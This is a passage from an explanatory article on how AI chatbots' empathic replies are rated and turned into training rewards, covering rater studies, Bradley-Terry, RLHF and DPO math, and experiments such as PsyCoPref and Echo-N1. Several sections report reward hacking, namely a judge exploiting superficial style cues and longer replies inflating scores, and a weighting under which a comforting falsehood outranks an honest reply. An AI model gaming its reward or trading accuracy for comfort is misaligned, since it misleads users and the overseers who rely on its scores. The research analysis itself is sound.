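| Questioning | "What was your dog like?" |

Almost every AI reply paraphrased the post, validated the writer's feelings and gave advice. The human writers paraphrased and advised nearly as often, but varied their other tactics more. About 17% of their replies disclosed a similar experience, which none of the AI replies did. Each model included a question in only 1% to 11% of its replies.

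The AI replies also put their tactics in much the same order. A typical reply might express sorrow, paraphrase and validate what the person said, then give advice and information linked back to their situation, with more reassurance in between. This template fitted 83% to 90% of the AI replies and 40% of the human ones. Because the researchers had built the template from these same replies, they also tested it on a fresh set, using a language model to label the tactics. The template fitted 60% to 83% of replies by three newer models and 6% of popular Reddit comments on the same posts. The compassionate reply to the dog message opens in a similar way, expressing sorrow and acknowledging a hard morning before giving the outline.

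Length probably doesn't explain the AI advantage in this study. The human replies averaged 234 words, the same as GPT-4 Turbo's and well above the other two models' averages of 147 and 166. The template could plausibly explain the advantage, but the researchers set out to describe it rather than test whether it causes high ratings. Comparing ratings of human replies that fit the template with ratings of those that don't would help test this, since people wrote both.

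Other surveys suggest that readers particularly reward explicit concern. In Lee and colleagues' second study, "sorry" and "really sorry" predicted higher empathy ratings. In Ovsyannikova and colleagues' fourth experiment, the AI outscored the crisis volunteers most on caring (3.24 to 2.69), and by about half as much on understanding and validation.

Readers did not seem to mind advice. Nearly all the well-liked AI replies to the 101 posts contained some, although raters using Lend an Ear mark a reply down for unsolicited advice. Perhaps the people who wrote those posts wanted advice, or perhaps advice bothers an onlooker less than the person receiving it.

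### The same tactics in every turn

A rater who sees one reply can't know whether the user has already had three like it. Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, applied the ten tactics to whole conversations. They measured "stickiness", the probability that a tactic used in one turn appears again in the supporter's next turn:

stickiness = P(tactic in this turn | tactic in the previous turn)

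Stickiness was between 0.50 and 0.56 in 322 emotional-support conversations with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2, compared with 0.27 in 50 conversations with human supporters. A common automatic measure of similarity in meaning gave almost the same result for both groups (0.86 and 0.87), so a developer relying on it would have missed the repetition.

Stickiness partly reflects how common a tactic is. If a chatbot gave advice in 80% of its turns, chosen at random, the stickiness of advice would be 0.80 even though no turn influenced the next. Zhan and colleagues therefore also calculated how often each tactic appeared when the previous turn had lacked it. The previous turn made little difference for people but a large difference for the models. Some of this effect may still come from the conversations, because a user who keeps asking what to do will keep getting advice. The human conversations came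 from Kumar and colleagues' research on people who wanted to feel heard. The models are also several years old.

The repetition may put users off. Zhan and colleagues found that users were less willing to talk to the chatbot again when stickiness was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.287. The association is modest and doesn't establish that repetition was the cause.

Suppose the dog's owner writes back that evening, "I keep thinking I hear her at the door." A second reply that again offers condolences, validation and tips might score as highly as the first with a reader who sees it alone. The owner might recognise the pattern and find the chatbot's response to grief formulaic. To catch this, raters would have to read the earlier conversation and judge whether the new reply adds anything.

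### Knowing who wrote the reply

In their second and third experiments, Ovsyannikova and colleagues told half the participants which replies came from AI. The AI's lead in compassion over the selected crowd workers was 0.65 points among participants who weren't told and 0.27 among those who were. Its lead over the crisis volunteers was 0.83 and 0.38 points, respectively. Participants who were told still picked the AI's reply over a crisis volunteer's 62% of the time, compared with 74% for those who weren't.

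The labels in these experiments were always true, so the results can't separate a penalty for AI from a bonus for people, but they do show that belief about authorship matters. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes an experiment that isolates the effect of this belief. Researchers gave every participant an AI-written reply and randomly labelled it as human or AI. Participants found the replies labelled human more empathic, but less so the more they suspected that the writer had used AI to edit them.

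Recipients may care about authorship more than onlookers do. In *AI can help people feel heard*, participants received a reply to their own situation. Ovsyannikova and colleagues note that these recipients felt equally heard by AI and by people when the replies were truthfully labeled as AI or human. In Ovsyannikova and colleagues' own experiments, onlookers still preferred the AI's replies when the labels were shown.

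### Rating AI higher and choosing people

Most surveys assign people a reply, but in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, participants chose the source. In the first study, they imagined themselves in 20 painful situations, such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died. Each time, they picked from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", then read and rated a reply that really came from that source.

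The 152 participants chose the human deck 57.1% of the time, yet rated the AI's replies 0.89 points higher on a seven-point scale. In a second study, 196 students chose the human deck 57.8% of the time and again rated the AI higher. The researchers call this the "AI empathy choice paradox". They report the same pattern in a final study, in which participants described events from their own lives and later received replies to some of them.

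The paradox arises partly because the choices and the ratings measured different things. Participants chose a deck before seeing the reply, so their choices measured how they felt about the source, while their ratings measured how they felt about the text. Someone can prefer a clumsy note from a person to a polished one from a machine without being inconsistent. The preference for people was also modest, and a quarter of participants in the first study chose AI more often than not.

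Better human replies nearly closed the gap in ratings. Undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies for the first two studies. The third study used replies from Ovsyannikova and colleagues' experiments, and the AI's lead in empathy ratings fell to 0.18 points. Participants chose people over the AI 62.1% of the time.

Some theorists argue that human empathy is valuable because it takes effort, but participants thought more effort had gone into the AI's replies than into the human ones. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Joshua Wenger, one of the researchers, says it is unclear whether participants really perceived effort or answered as if the AI were a person. Replies that seemed to take more effort also tended to get higher empathy ratings, and this link was stronger for human replies than for the AI's.

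Wenger also suggests that AI empathy might be most valuable when no person is available. The decks didn't test that situation, because participants could always choose a human reply. The decks also didn't include replies from friends. Wenger's colleague Daryl Cameron says he might accept less skilful empathy from someone who knows him well.

### Readers with different preferences

An average rating can hide consistent differences between readers. In *Your Mileage May Vary*, Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco (2025) analysed more than 1,300 comparisons of AI replies to personal dilemmas, such as a relative asking for money when you're short of it. About 200 people, mostly in the UK, made the comparisons and filled in a questionnaire about their cognitive and affective empathy. The researchers split the participants at the median score and ranked nine models separately for each half.

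Participants with high empathy scores ranked Llama 3 70B in their top two, though it came fifth overall. Those with low scores ranked Qwen1.5-110B in their top two. The models' styles may explain the difference. In the examples the researchers examined, nearly half of Llama's reply acknowledged feelings before any guidance appeared, while Qwen's moved quickly to concrete suggestions, including things to say. Participants called Llama's replies emotionally intelligent in 82% of its evaluations and Qwen's in 58%.

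Llama also used the fewest emotion words of the nine models. A program that measured compassion by counting words such as "happy" or "sad" would have ranked it last, even though the most empathic readers liked it best. Such a count would miss sentences like "You have every right to feel that way," which express compassion without naming an emotion.

These rankings are uncertain. The researchers compared each model with the same reference model, which leaves about 160 comparisons per model if they were evenly spread, or 80 for each half of the participants. With 80 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The evidence for differences between countries is even weaker. Qwen's rank differed by up to seven places between UK and US participants, but only 26 participants were from the US. Wang and colleagues partly attribute the difference to higher empathy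 among UK participants, but their table lists higher scores for US participants.

Ovsyannikova and colleagues found no credible evidence that participants' own empathy affected their compassion ratings. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Wang and colleagues' result, because participants in the two studies answered different questions. Readers may agree that one reply is more compassionate and still disagree about whether it is the better answer to a dilemma. A developer who asks only "Which reply is better?" will mix the two judgments, and the answer may depend on who the raters are.

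### Tone and ratings of other qualities

The wording of a reply can also affect how people judge its accuracy. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write replies that varied in assertiveness and asked crowd workers to mark the errors. The workers were less likely to report factual errors when the wording was more assertive.

Warmth might have a similar effect, though that experiment didn't test it. In both Lee and colleagues' first study and the study of the ten tactics, ratings of appropriateness followed the same pattern as ratings of empathy. A kind tone may have raised readers' opinion of everything else, or the kinder replies may really have been more appropriate.

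The dog-and-report replies could show whether tone affects ratings of usefulness. Each rater would see one reply and score only the usefulness of the outline, which is the same in both. If the outline scored higher after "I'm so sorry about your dog" than after "It was only a dog", tone would have affected the rating. A developer who finds this effect could have different raters judge only what is left after the deletion test.

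### Onlookers, recipients and later benefit

Reader surveys are good evidence of how a reply comes across to people with nothing at stake. A developer can use them to find wording that most readers consider cold, or to compare two drafts of the same message. Ovsyannikova and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not hold for the people who receive the replies.

Participants in the third choice study read the same collection of replies while imagining that the events had happened to them, which gives a rough idea of how much viewpoint affects the ratings. The AI's lead in empathy was 3% of the rating scale's range. Among onlookers who also knew whether a reply came from the AI, its lead in compassion had been 7% to 13%. Viewpoint may not explain the whole difference, because the participants in the choice study were students and saw only replies from the source they had picked.

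Recipients can report whether a reply made them feel understood, but like onlookers, they usually rate it before its effects are known.

Clinical trials can measure later benefit. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* cites one suggesting that a therapy chatbot can reduce symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. But such a trial tests a whole programme of conversations, so it can't show how much the wording contributed. To test whether compassion ratings predict benefit, a researcher could randomly assign users to replies that earlier readers had rated high or low, keep the practical help the same, and ask the users a week later how they were doing.

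## How labels become a reward

A preference model gives each reply a score called a reward. A few equations describe how labels determine the rewards, how the rewards change a chatbot's replies, and what happens to disagreements between raters. In the examples below, the warm reply and the plain reply are the compassionate and neutral replies to the user whose dog died.

### The Bradley-Terry model

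Most RLHF methods rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out. The model assumes that each reply has a fixed reward and that a rater's impression of it is the reward plus a random error. The rater picks whichever reply makes the better impression. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the chance of picking the warm reply is:

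P(warm preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

The gap is the warm reply's reward minus the plain reply's. A gap of 0 gives a 50% probability that a rater prefers the warm reply, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the gap, so a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that the added amount can even differ from prompt to prompt without affecting the predicted preferences. A developer therefore can't use these rewards to check whether a chatbot is more compassionate about dead pets than about lost jobs.

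To fit the rewards, the developer minimises a loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the labels. For one pair:

loss = −ln P(the rater's choice)

The loss is 0.13 if the model scores the preferred reply 2 points above the other reply and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

Suppose many raters compare the two replies and 62% of the labels favour the warm one. The average loss is −0.62 ln P − 0.38 ln(1 − P), where P is the predicted probability that a rater prefers the warm reply. Its slope with respect to the gap is P − 0.62, so the loss is lowest when P equals 0.62. The gap is then ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49.

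When a pair has only one label, the observed share of labels favouring either response is 0% or 100%, so a larger reward gap in favour of the preferred response always lowers the loss. The preference model can learn moderate gaps only because it is a neural network that gives similar pairs similar scores. Developers also stop training early or penalise large rewards.

### Turning scores and categories into training data

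Raters often give scores, which a developer can convert into pairs. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compares two scores for the same prompt and records "response 1", "response 2" or "equal". Suppose a lenient rater gives the warm reply 5 and the plain reply 4, and a strict rater gives them 3 and 2. Both raters' scores produce the same pair, with the warm reply preferred. If a score is the rater's view of the reply plus a constant for that rater's leniency, subtracting one of the rater's scores from another removes the constant.

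Averaging raw scores across different raters doesn't remove differences in how strictly they score. If the lenient rater sees only the plain reply and the strict rater sees only the warm one, the plain reply scores higher, 4 to 3. If both raters score both replies, the warm reply averages 4 and the plain one 3, which preserves the gap between them. But the averages still depend on who was on the panel, since two strict raters would have produced 3 and 2.

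Raters can differ widely. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which concerns aesthetic ratings, individual raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Subtracting each rater's average would correct the first difference but not the second. Converting each rater's scores to pairs corrects both but discards how far apart the scores were, so a rater who gives 5 and 1 produces the same label as one who gives 3 and 2.

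Categories can be turned into preference pairs in the same way if they have an order. Suppose a rater labels ten replies to one prompt and calls five compassionate, four neutral and one insensitive. Of the 45 pairs, 16 are ties and 29 have a winner. Twenty of those 29 rank a compassionate reply above a neutral one, and only nine include the insensitive reply. The preference model would mostly learn to prefer compassionate replies to neutral ones, even if the developer was mainly concerned about cruelty. Giving more weight to the nine pairs with the insensitive reply would help. A developer who adds a "preachy" label must also decide whether a preachy reply beats a neutral one.

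Developers can also skip pairs and train a network to predict raters' scores directly. The usual method, least-squares regression, minimises the squared error, so its best prediction for a reply is the average score. Lenient raters therefore raise the reward unless the developer corrects for their leniency. If raters assign categories instead of scores, a network can estimate the probability that a rater would call a reply compassionate. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that this kind of classifier needs no paired data.

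When several raters label the same pair, the developer can keep the 62% as a "soft" label or take a majority vote. Voting exaggerates the preference, even though the raters' opinions are the same. If three randomly chosen raters label each pair, the warm reply wins the vote about 68% of the time, and the learned gap rises from 0.49 to 0.74. With 25 raters per pair, the warm reply wins about 89% of the time, and the gap is about 2.1.

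### Two ways to get 62%

A soft label still doesn't show why the raters disagreed. Suppose 60% of raters like warmth and prefer the warm reply nine times in ten, while the other 40% find warmth intrusive and prefer the warm reply two times in ten. The share of labels favouring warmth is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62%.

Alternatively, suppose everyone prefers the warm reply nine times in ten, but 35% of the labels are flipped by mistake, perhaps because of a confusing rating page. The share is then 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.35, which is also 62%.

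The pooled preference model learns a gap of 0.49 whether raters are divided or the labels contain errors. If raters are divided, that gap fits neither group. The right gap is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, for the people who like warmth and −1.39 for the others, so a developer might let users choose a tone. If the labels contain errors, the right gap is 2.20 for everyone, and the developer should fix the rating page. More labels of the same kind won't show which situation the developer is in, because raters would keep choosing the warmer response 62% of the time in both.

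Knowing which labels came from the same person can help. Suppose each rater judges the pair twice, without remembering the first answer. Among the divided raters, the two answers match 76% of the time. If mistakes are random, the answers match only 53% of the time. But if 35% of raters consistently misread the instructions and choose the reply they like less, the answers match 82% of the time, the same rate as if those raters really preferred plain replies. Researchers would then have to ask raters why they chose as they did to tell confusion from taste, as Jafari and colleagues did with their psychiatrists.

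Theoretical results show that anonymous comparisons are not enough to learn how raters differ. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about the raters, a broad class of statistical methods cannot reliably estimate how much their reward gaps vary. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying the types of rater requires rankings of three or more replies. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a less demanding result, that two comparisons per rater are enough under certain assumptions about how preferences depend on a reply's features. Both approaches need several judgments linked to the same person, which a pool of single labels does not provide.

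### From rewards to replies

Once the preference model is ready, the developer trains the chatbot to earn high rewards without moving too far from the model it started as. The usual objective is:

average reward − β × KL(new model, original model)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the new model's probabilities for replies differ from the original model's. The number β sets the penalty for moving away. (Halpern and colleagues use β for the inverse, so a large value in their survey means a weak penalty.)

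*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best possible solution. Setting the slope of the objective to zero for each reply, while requiring all the probabilities to add up to 1, gives ln(new probability) = ln(original probability) + reward/β + a constant. Taking exponentials gives:

new probability = original probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

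Dividing by Z, the total over all replies, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists call this form the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) says language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

When there are only two possible replies, training multiplies the odds of the warm one by exp(gap/β). For a gap of 0.49 and a β of 0.1, that is exp(4.9), or about 134. If the two replies were equally likely before training, the chatbot gives the warm one about 99% of the time afterward. The table shows how often it would give the warm reply for other starting shares and values of β.

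| Original share of warm replies | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 73% | 99% |
| 10% | 15% | 23% | 94% |
| 1% | 2% | 3% | 57% |

The chatbot's replies match the raters' 62% only when β is 1 and the replies start out equally likely. In the extreme case, the minority's preference can almost disappear from the replies, even when the preference model predicts the raters perfectly. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this "preference collapse" and proposes a different penalty that would make the chatbot's probabilities match the raters' preferences.

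Matching is sensible if a user asks which drink people like, but it would do little for the grieving dog owner. Suppose 62% of users would prefer the warm reply. A chatbot that always gives the warm reply satisfies 62% of users, while one that gives it at random 62% of the time satisfies 0.62² + 0.38², or 53%, because many of the plain replies go to people who wanted the warm one. The minority benefits only if the chatbot can work out which users want the plain reply.

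The 99% figure assumes that both replies start out equally likely, which is rare for two specific texts. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of replies from two small models, one reply was usually far more likely than the other. They suggest length as a possible reason, since a text's probability generally falls with each extra word. The warm reply is longer than the plain one, so its exact wording probably starts out much less likely. The calculation is more realistic when it compares the combined probability of all warm replies with that of all plain ones, provided the rewards within each group are similar.

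A real chatbot can also give far more than two kinds of reply. If a gushing reply that no rater saw gets a higher reward than both the warm and the plain one, the same formula favours it. Errors in the preference model therefore become more serious as training optimises harder for reward, which experiments on over-optimisation examine directly. Small errors matter even with two replies. If the 62% came from only 100 labels, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52.5% to 71.5%. At the bottom of that range, the chatbot would give the warm reply 73% of the time, and at the top it would almost never give the plain one.

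Finally, training may never reach the optimum, because a network has limited flexibility and developers often stop early. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that with a small β, a model that cannot reach the optimum tends to concentrate on a handful of outputs. The argument concerns rewards that mark an output as right or wrong, so it is only suggestive for tone. But such a chatbot might give everyone the same approved condolence, even though the optimum would keep every warm reply the original model could write.

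### The same objective in DPO

DPO aims at the same optimum without a separate preference model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula for the new probabilities around, so that it gives the reward:

reward = β × ln(new probability / original probability) + β × ln Z

Z is the same for both replies to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is a gap that the developer can calculate from the chatbot's own probabilities:

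gap = β × [ln(new/original) for the preferred reply − ln(new/original) for the rejected reply]

DPO puts this gap into the Bradley-Terry loss and adjusts the chatbot to reduce that loss. With the 62% labels, the loss is again lowest at a gap of 0.49. If the two replies start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the warm reply ends up with 99% of their combined probability, as before. The 62% is still ambiguous, because DPO uses the same pooled labels.

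Before training, the new and original probabilities are equal, so every gap is 0. Each step then raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, with a larger increase for pairs the chatbot currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could produce degenerate text. But the weighting can also amplify labelling mistakes. If a rater accidentally prefers "It was only a dog" and the chatbot has learned the opposite from many other labels, the mistaken pair gets a large weight.

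The loss depends only on the difference between the two replies, so it can fall while both become less likely, as long as the rejected reply's probability falls faster. The lost probability goes to replies that may not appear in the data. In RLHF, the preference model would score such replies when the chatbot produced them, but basic DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs and doesn't score anything else the chatbot has started to write.

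In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF on controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. Xiao and colleagues cite later work that found DPO inferior. We can't tell from the equations which method is better, because the equations describe the optimum and the two methods differ in how they approach it.

### Combining empathy, accuracy and safety

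A developer may want separate scores for several qualities. Fang and colleagues describe combining such scores with a weighted sum:

reward = (weight₁ × empathy) + (weight₂ × accuracy) + (weight₃ × safety)

Suppose the dog's owner asks, "Would she have lived if I'd gone to the vet sooner?" One reply says, "There was nothing you could have done." Raters give it 5 for empathy and 2 for accuracy, because nobody knows that it is true. Another says, "Perhaps, but the early signs are very easy to miss", and gets 3 for empathy and 5 for accuracy. Both get the same score for safety, so the ranking depends on how empathy and accuracy are weighted against each other. If the split is 70% empathy and 30% accuracy, the reassuring reply scores higher, by 4.1 to 3.6. If the split is equal, the more honest reply scores higher, by 4 to 3.5. The two replies tie when empathy has 60%.

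Whether the weight should be above or below 60% is a value judgment about how much comfort is worth a possible falsehood, so no rating experiment can determine it. A developer could ask raters which reply they prefer overall and calculate the weights that best predict their answers. These weights would describe the raters' priorities, but somebody would still have to decide whether to adopt them and explain why those raters should speak for the users.

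A quality's influence on the reward depends on how much its scores vary as well as on its weight. The experts in Badawi and colleagues' study gave the chatbots similar average scores for safety but more varied ones for guidance. If the two were weighted equally, guidance would largely decide the ranking. Rescaling both to the same spread would give safety more influence, but it might also turn trivial differences in safety into large differences in reward.

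If the reward is a weighted sum of scores with fixed weights, a reply's high warmth score can offset its low safety score. A developer can prevent this by rejecting every reply below a minimum safety score before comparing the rest, though choosing the minimum is also a value judgment. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a preference model with a "gating" layer that changes the weights to suit the task. The layer could give empathy more weight when a user is grieving than when a user needs help with a spreadsheet. The developer then has to decide which examples to use to train the layer to set these weights.

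### Hidden context and the Borda count

The raters' priorities also affect a single overall label, but they aren't part of the preference model's input. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but is missing from that input, such as the rater's identity, mood or reading of the instructions.

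They demonstrated one kind with a public dataset in which raters had judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They tested preference models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52.4% of the time. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels did so 3.7% of the time, but it was no better than chance at recognising the more helpful of two ordinary replies. A model trained on both sets scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. Something similar could happen if a developer pooled labels from teams with different rules about replies that don't mention the dog's death.

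Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooled Bradley-Terry training ranks replies by their Borda count, which is the share of raters who prefer a reply to another, averaged over all the other replies. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. When the loss is at its minimum, each reply's predicted win rate, averaged over the other replies, equals its actual average win rate. A reply with a higher reward always has a higher predicted average, so ranking replies by reward also ranks them by their actual average.

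With two replies, this is majority rule, but with three it can overturn the majority. Suppose 62% of raters prefer the warm reply to the plain one, and the developer adds a copy of the plain reply with a typo. Everyone prefers the plain reply to its copy, and 62% prefer the warm reply to either.

| Reply | Against warm | Against plain | Against plain with error | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
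| Warm | – | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Plain | 38% | – | 100% | 69% |
| Plain with error | 38% | 0% | – | 19% |

The plain reply now has the highest reward, about 0.21 above the warm one. At a β of 0.1 and equal starting odds, the chatbot would give it rather than the warm reply about 90% of the time. The developer has reversed the chatbot's tone by adding a typing error, even though no rater has changed their mind. This could plausibly happen in practice because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to replies with close neighbours, but the developer must first define how similar two replies have to be.

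Taking a majority vote on each pair before training would put the warm reply back on top, but it would also erase the 38%. Halpern and colleagues explain that training then follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head votes each reply wins. Raters could also change the result by answering strategically. If 15% of them falsely said they preferred the copy to the clean plain reply, the plain reply's Borda count would fall to 61.5%, just below the warm reply's.

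The Borda count also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. Suppose 70% of users would be 1 point less satisfied with the warm reply than with the plain one, while 30% would be 5 points more satisfied. The warm reply is better on average, by 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1, or 0.8 points, but 70% of the labels pick the plain reply, so the learned reward ranks it higher. Regression on honest satisfaction scores would rank the warm reply higher. Forming pairs removes differences in leniency, but it also removes differences in strength of feeling, so the developer faces a trade-off. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving more influence to people with extreme preferences could be dangerous.

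They also prove that the learned ranking does match average satisfaction when hidden context acts like the same kind of random noise for every reply. That assumption is plausible for careless clicking but less so for warmth, since raters may differ widely over an effusive condolence and hardly at all over a plain outline.

For the Borda result, Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited labels, pairs drawn with equal probability, and a preference model that can give each reply any reward, independently of the others. Halpern and colleagues relax the assumption about pairs, so that replies compared more often count for more in the average. The assumption of independent rewards never holds exactly, because a network uses the same parameters to score every reply. Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which every rater prefers one reply and a simple preference model still gives the other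 a higher reward, but these cases don't show how often this happens. In a small simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the learned rewards followed the Borda count closely, but a dataset of real conversations has few labels for any one prompt and is much further from the theorem's conditions.

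## Training experiments that reward empathy or warmth

Four recent experiments trained language models to be more empathetic or warmer, then tested what else changed. Three used preference data to build a reward for empathy, and two of these show signs of over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising the reward after the replies have stopped improving. When a model finds a shortcut to a high reward, such as writing longer replies, researchers call it reward hacking. The fourth experiment trained models on warmly worded examples, without a reward.

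### Counselling replies labelled by GPT-4o

Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, built PsyCoPref, a set of preference pairs for counselling. They collected 26,483 client messages from existing datasets. For each message, four models drawn at random from a pool of 20 each replied as a therapist. GPT-4o then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on each of seven principles, which the researchers had drawn up with experts in social work and psychiatry. The principles cover empathy, relevance, clarity, avoiding harm, encouraging self-exploration, supporting the client's autonomy and recognising how ready the client is to change.

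In each pair, the reply with the higher average score was labelled as preferred. The researchers kept only pairs whose averages differed by at least 1 point, which left 34,329 pairs for training and 2,324 for testing. To check the labels, two psychotherapists judged a random sample of 200 pairs. One agreed with PsyCoPref's labels on 184 pairs and the other on 170, and they agreed with each other on 174. If each therapist chose the first and second reply about equally often, their agreement with each other gives a kappa of about 0.74, which is high for a judgment of this kind. But because the sample excluded pairs with a difference of less than 1 point, the check gives little evidence about how reliable the labels would be for replies of similar quality.

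The researchers trained two preference models on the pairs and compared them with general-purpose ones.

| Model | Accuracy on PsyCoPref's test pairs |
|---|---|
| Trained on PsyCoPref, 3 billion parameters | 98.1% |
| Trained on PsyCoPref, 8 billion parameters | 97.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prompted to rank replies | 88.2% |
| Nemotron 70B, general-purpose preference model | 87.3% |
| Skywork 27B, general-purpose preference model | 69.2% |
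| Skywork 8B, general-purpose preference model | 57.9% |

Accuracy here means agreement with GPT-4o, which also labelled the test pairs. The therapists agreed with GPT-4o on 88.5% of pairs on average. If that rate holds for the test set, a model that matches GPT-4o 98% of the time must match a therapist between about 86.5% and 90.5% of the time. Nemotron could match a therapist from 76% to 99% of the time, depending on how often the two disagree with GPT-4o on the same pairs. The table therefore doesn't show which model would best predict a therapist's choice.

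Zhang, Eack and Chen first trained a chatbot with ordinary DPO on the fixed pairs. They also tried an iterative version. In each round, the chatbot wrote eight replies to a message, the preference model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO. GPT-4o judged each reply against one it had written itself. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model won 29.3% of these comparisons before this training, 72.9% after ordinary DPO and 87.0% after the iterative version.

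Some of that gain came from longer responses. When the researchers told the models to keep their responses about as long as GPT-4o's, the three figures fell to 18.5%, 49.3% and 77.0%. At equal length, the small model trained with ordinary DPO did about as well as GPT-4o, although it had seemed well ahead before.

The therapists also compared 200 pairs of replies without a fixed order and preferred the iteratively trained model overall. This is the best evidence in the paper, because the therapists had no part in the reward. They found the trained model's replies less clear than GPT-4o's when the trained model had no length limit. The researchers call GPT-4o a reliable evaluator because its choices matched the therapists' in 82.5% of cases. That match is weaker evidence than it appears, because GPT-4o picked the trained model about 82% of the time across the two length settings. Someone who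 always chose the trained model without reading the replies would have agreed with GPT-4o about as often.

### A judge that has to show its reasoning

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a companion chatbot for the company NatureSelect. They worried that raters asked to judge empathy would follow their own preferences instead of the user's, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro infer what each user was like and needed from conversations that people had annotated. Gemini then wrote five replies, graded from 1 to 5 with a reason for each grade, and the original annotator checked the results. Gemini improved the weaker replies until it had one "golden" version, which the researchers paired with lower-scoring replies.

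When Gemini revised replies already graded 4 or 5, it often overworked them and their grades dropped to 3, so the researchers let it rewrite only replies graded 3 or below.

The researchers used the pairs to train a judge, a language model that compares two replies and explains its choice. They tested it on material like its training data and on replies from a model not represented in that data.

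| Judge | Familiar test set | Replies by an unfamiliar model |
|---|---|---|
| WorldPM 72B, trained on the same pairs | 98.00% | 78.29% |
| Echo-N1's judge, 32 billion parameters | 93.30% | 69.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 88.83% | 91.97% |
| Echo-N1's judge, 8 billion parameters | 83.15% | 53.50% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 77.65% | 56.57% |

WorldPM gives each reply a single score. The other judges had to pick the right reply twice, with the order swapped the second time, so random guessing would succeed about 25% of the time.

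Zhang, Sun and colleagues conclude that general language models are unreliable judges of both empathy and human-likeness. Their evidence on human-likeness is strong, since Gemini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly identified whether a person or a machine had written a line only 42% to 51% of the time. Their empathy results suggest the opposite conclusion, because Gemini beat the specially trained judge by 23 points on unfamiliar replies. They argue more convincingly that Gemini is slow and expensive for training that requires thousands of judgments, because it needed a very long prompt to judge well and did much worse with a shorter one.

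The judge was trained with reinforcement learning. In one version, it earned full credit whenever it chose the right reply, regardless of its reasoning. This reward soon levelled off, and the judge's accuracy on held-out data then fell. The researchers found that it had learned to rely on superficial features of style. To fix this, they also scored the judge's reasoning, in four steps.

1. The judge writes out what the user seems to be like, what they need at this moment and how well each reply meets that need.
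2. It names the better reply. The outcome score is 1 if the choice matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
3. A process score between 0 and 1 reflects how many of the expected reasoning steps appear and whether the judge followed its instructions.
4. The training procedure multiplies the two scores, and the product is the reward.

If the label prefers the compassionate reply about the dog to the neutral one, a judge that picks the compassionate reply and covers three of the four expected steps would earn about 0.75. A judge that guesses correctly with no reasoning would earn 0, and so would one that gives a thoughtful explanation but picks the wrong reply. If the procedure added the scores instead of multiplying them, the judge that picked the wrong reply would still get credit for sounding thoughtful.

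Held-out accuracy kept improving with the combined reward, which is reasonable evidence that the remedy helped in this experiment. The written reasoning may still not have produced the verdict, because a model can learn to write the expected steps and choose on other grounds. Someone also has to decide what the expected steps are, which still requires writing a good guideline.

The finished judge then supplied the reward for the chatbot, a version of Qwen3-32B. It compared each new reply with a middling one written by Gemini, and the chatbot earned a point only if its reply was better. A second judge rewarded replies that sounded human. Gemini evaluated the trained chatbot, Echo-N1, which won 79.9% of comparisons with the model it started from and 95.5% with Doubao 1.5 Character, a commercial model, but only 38.0% with Kimi-K2. In 30 simulated conversations with difficult users, Echo-N1 met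 the standard for success in 14, compared with none for its starting model and four for Doubao.

### How the rewards went wrong

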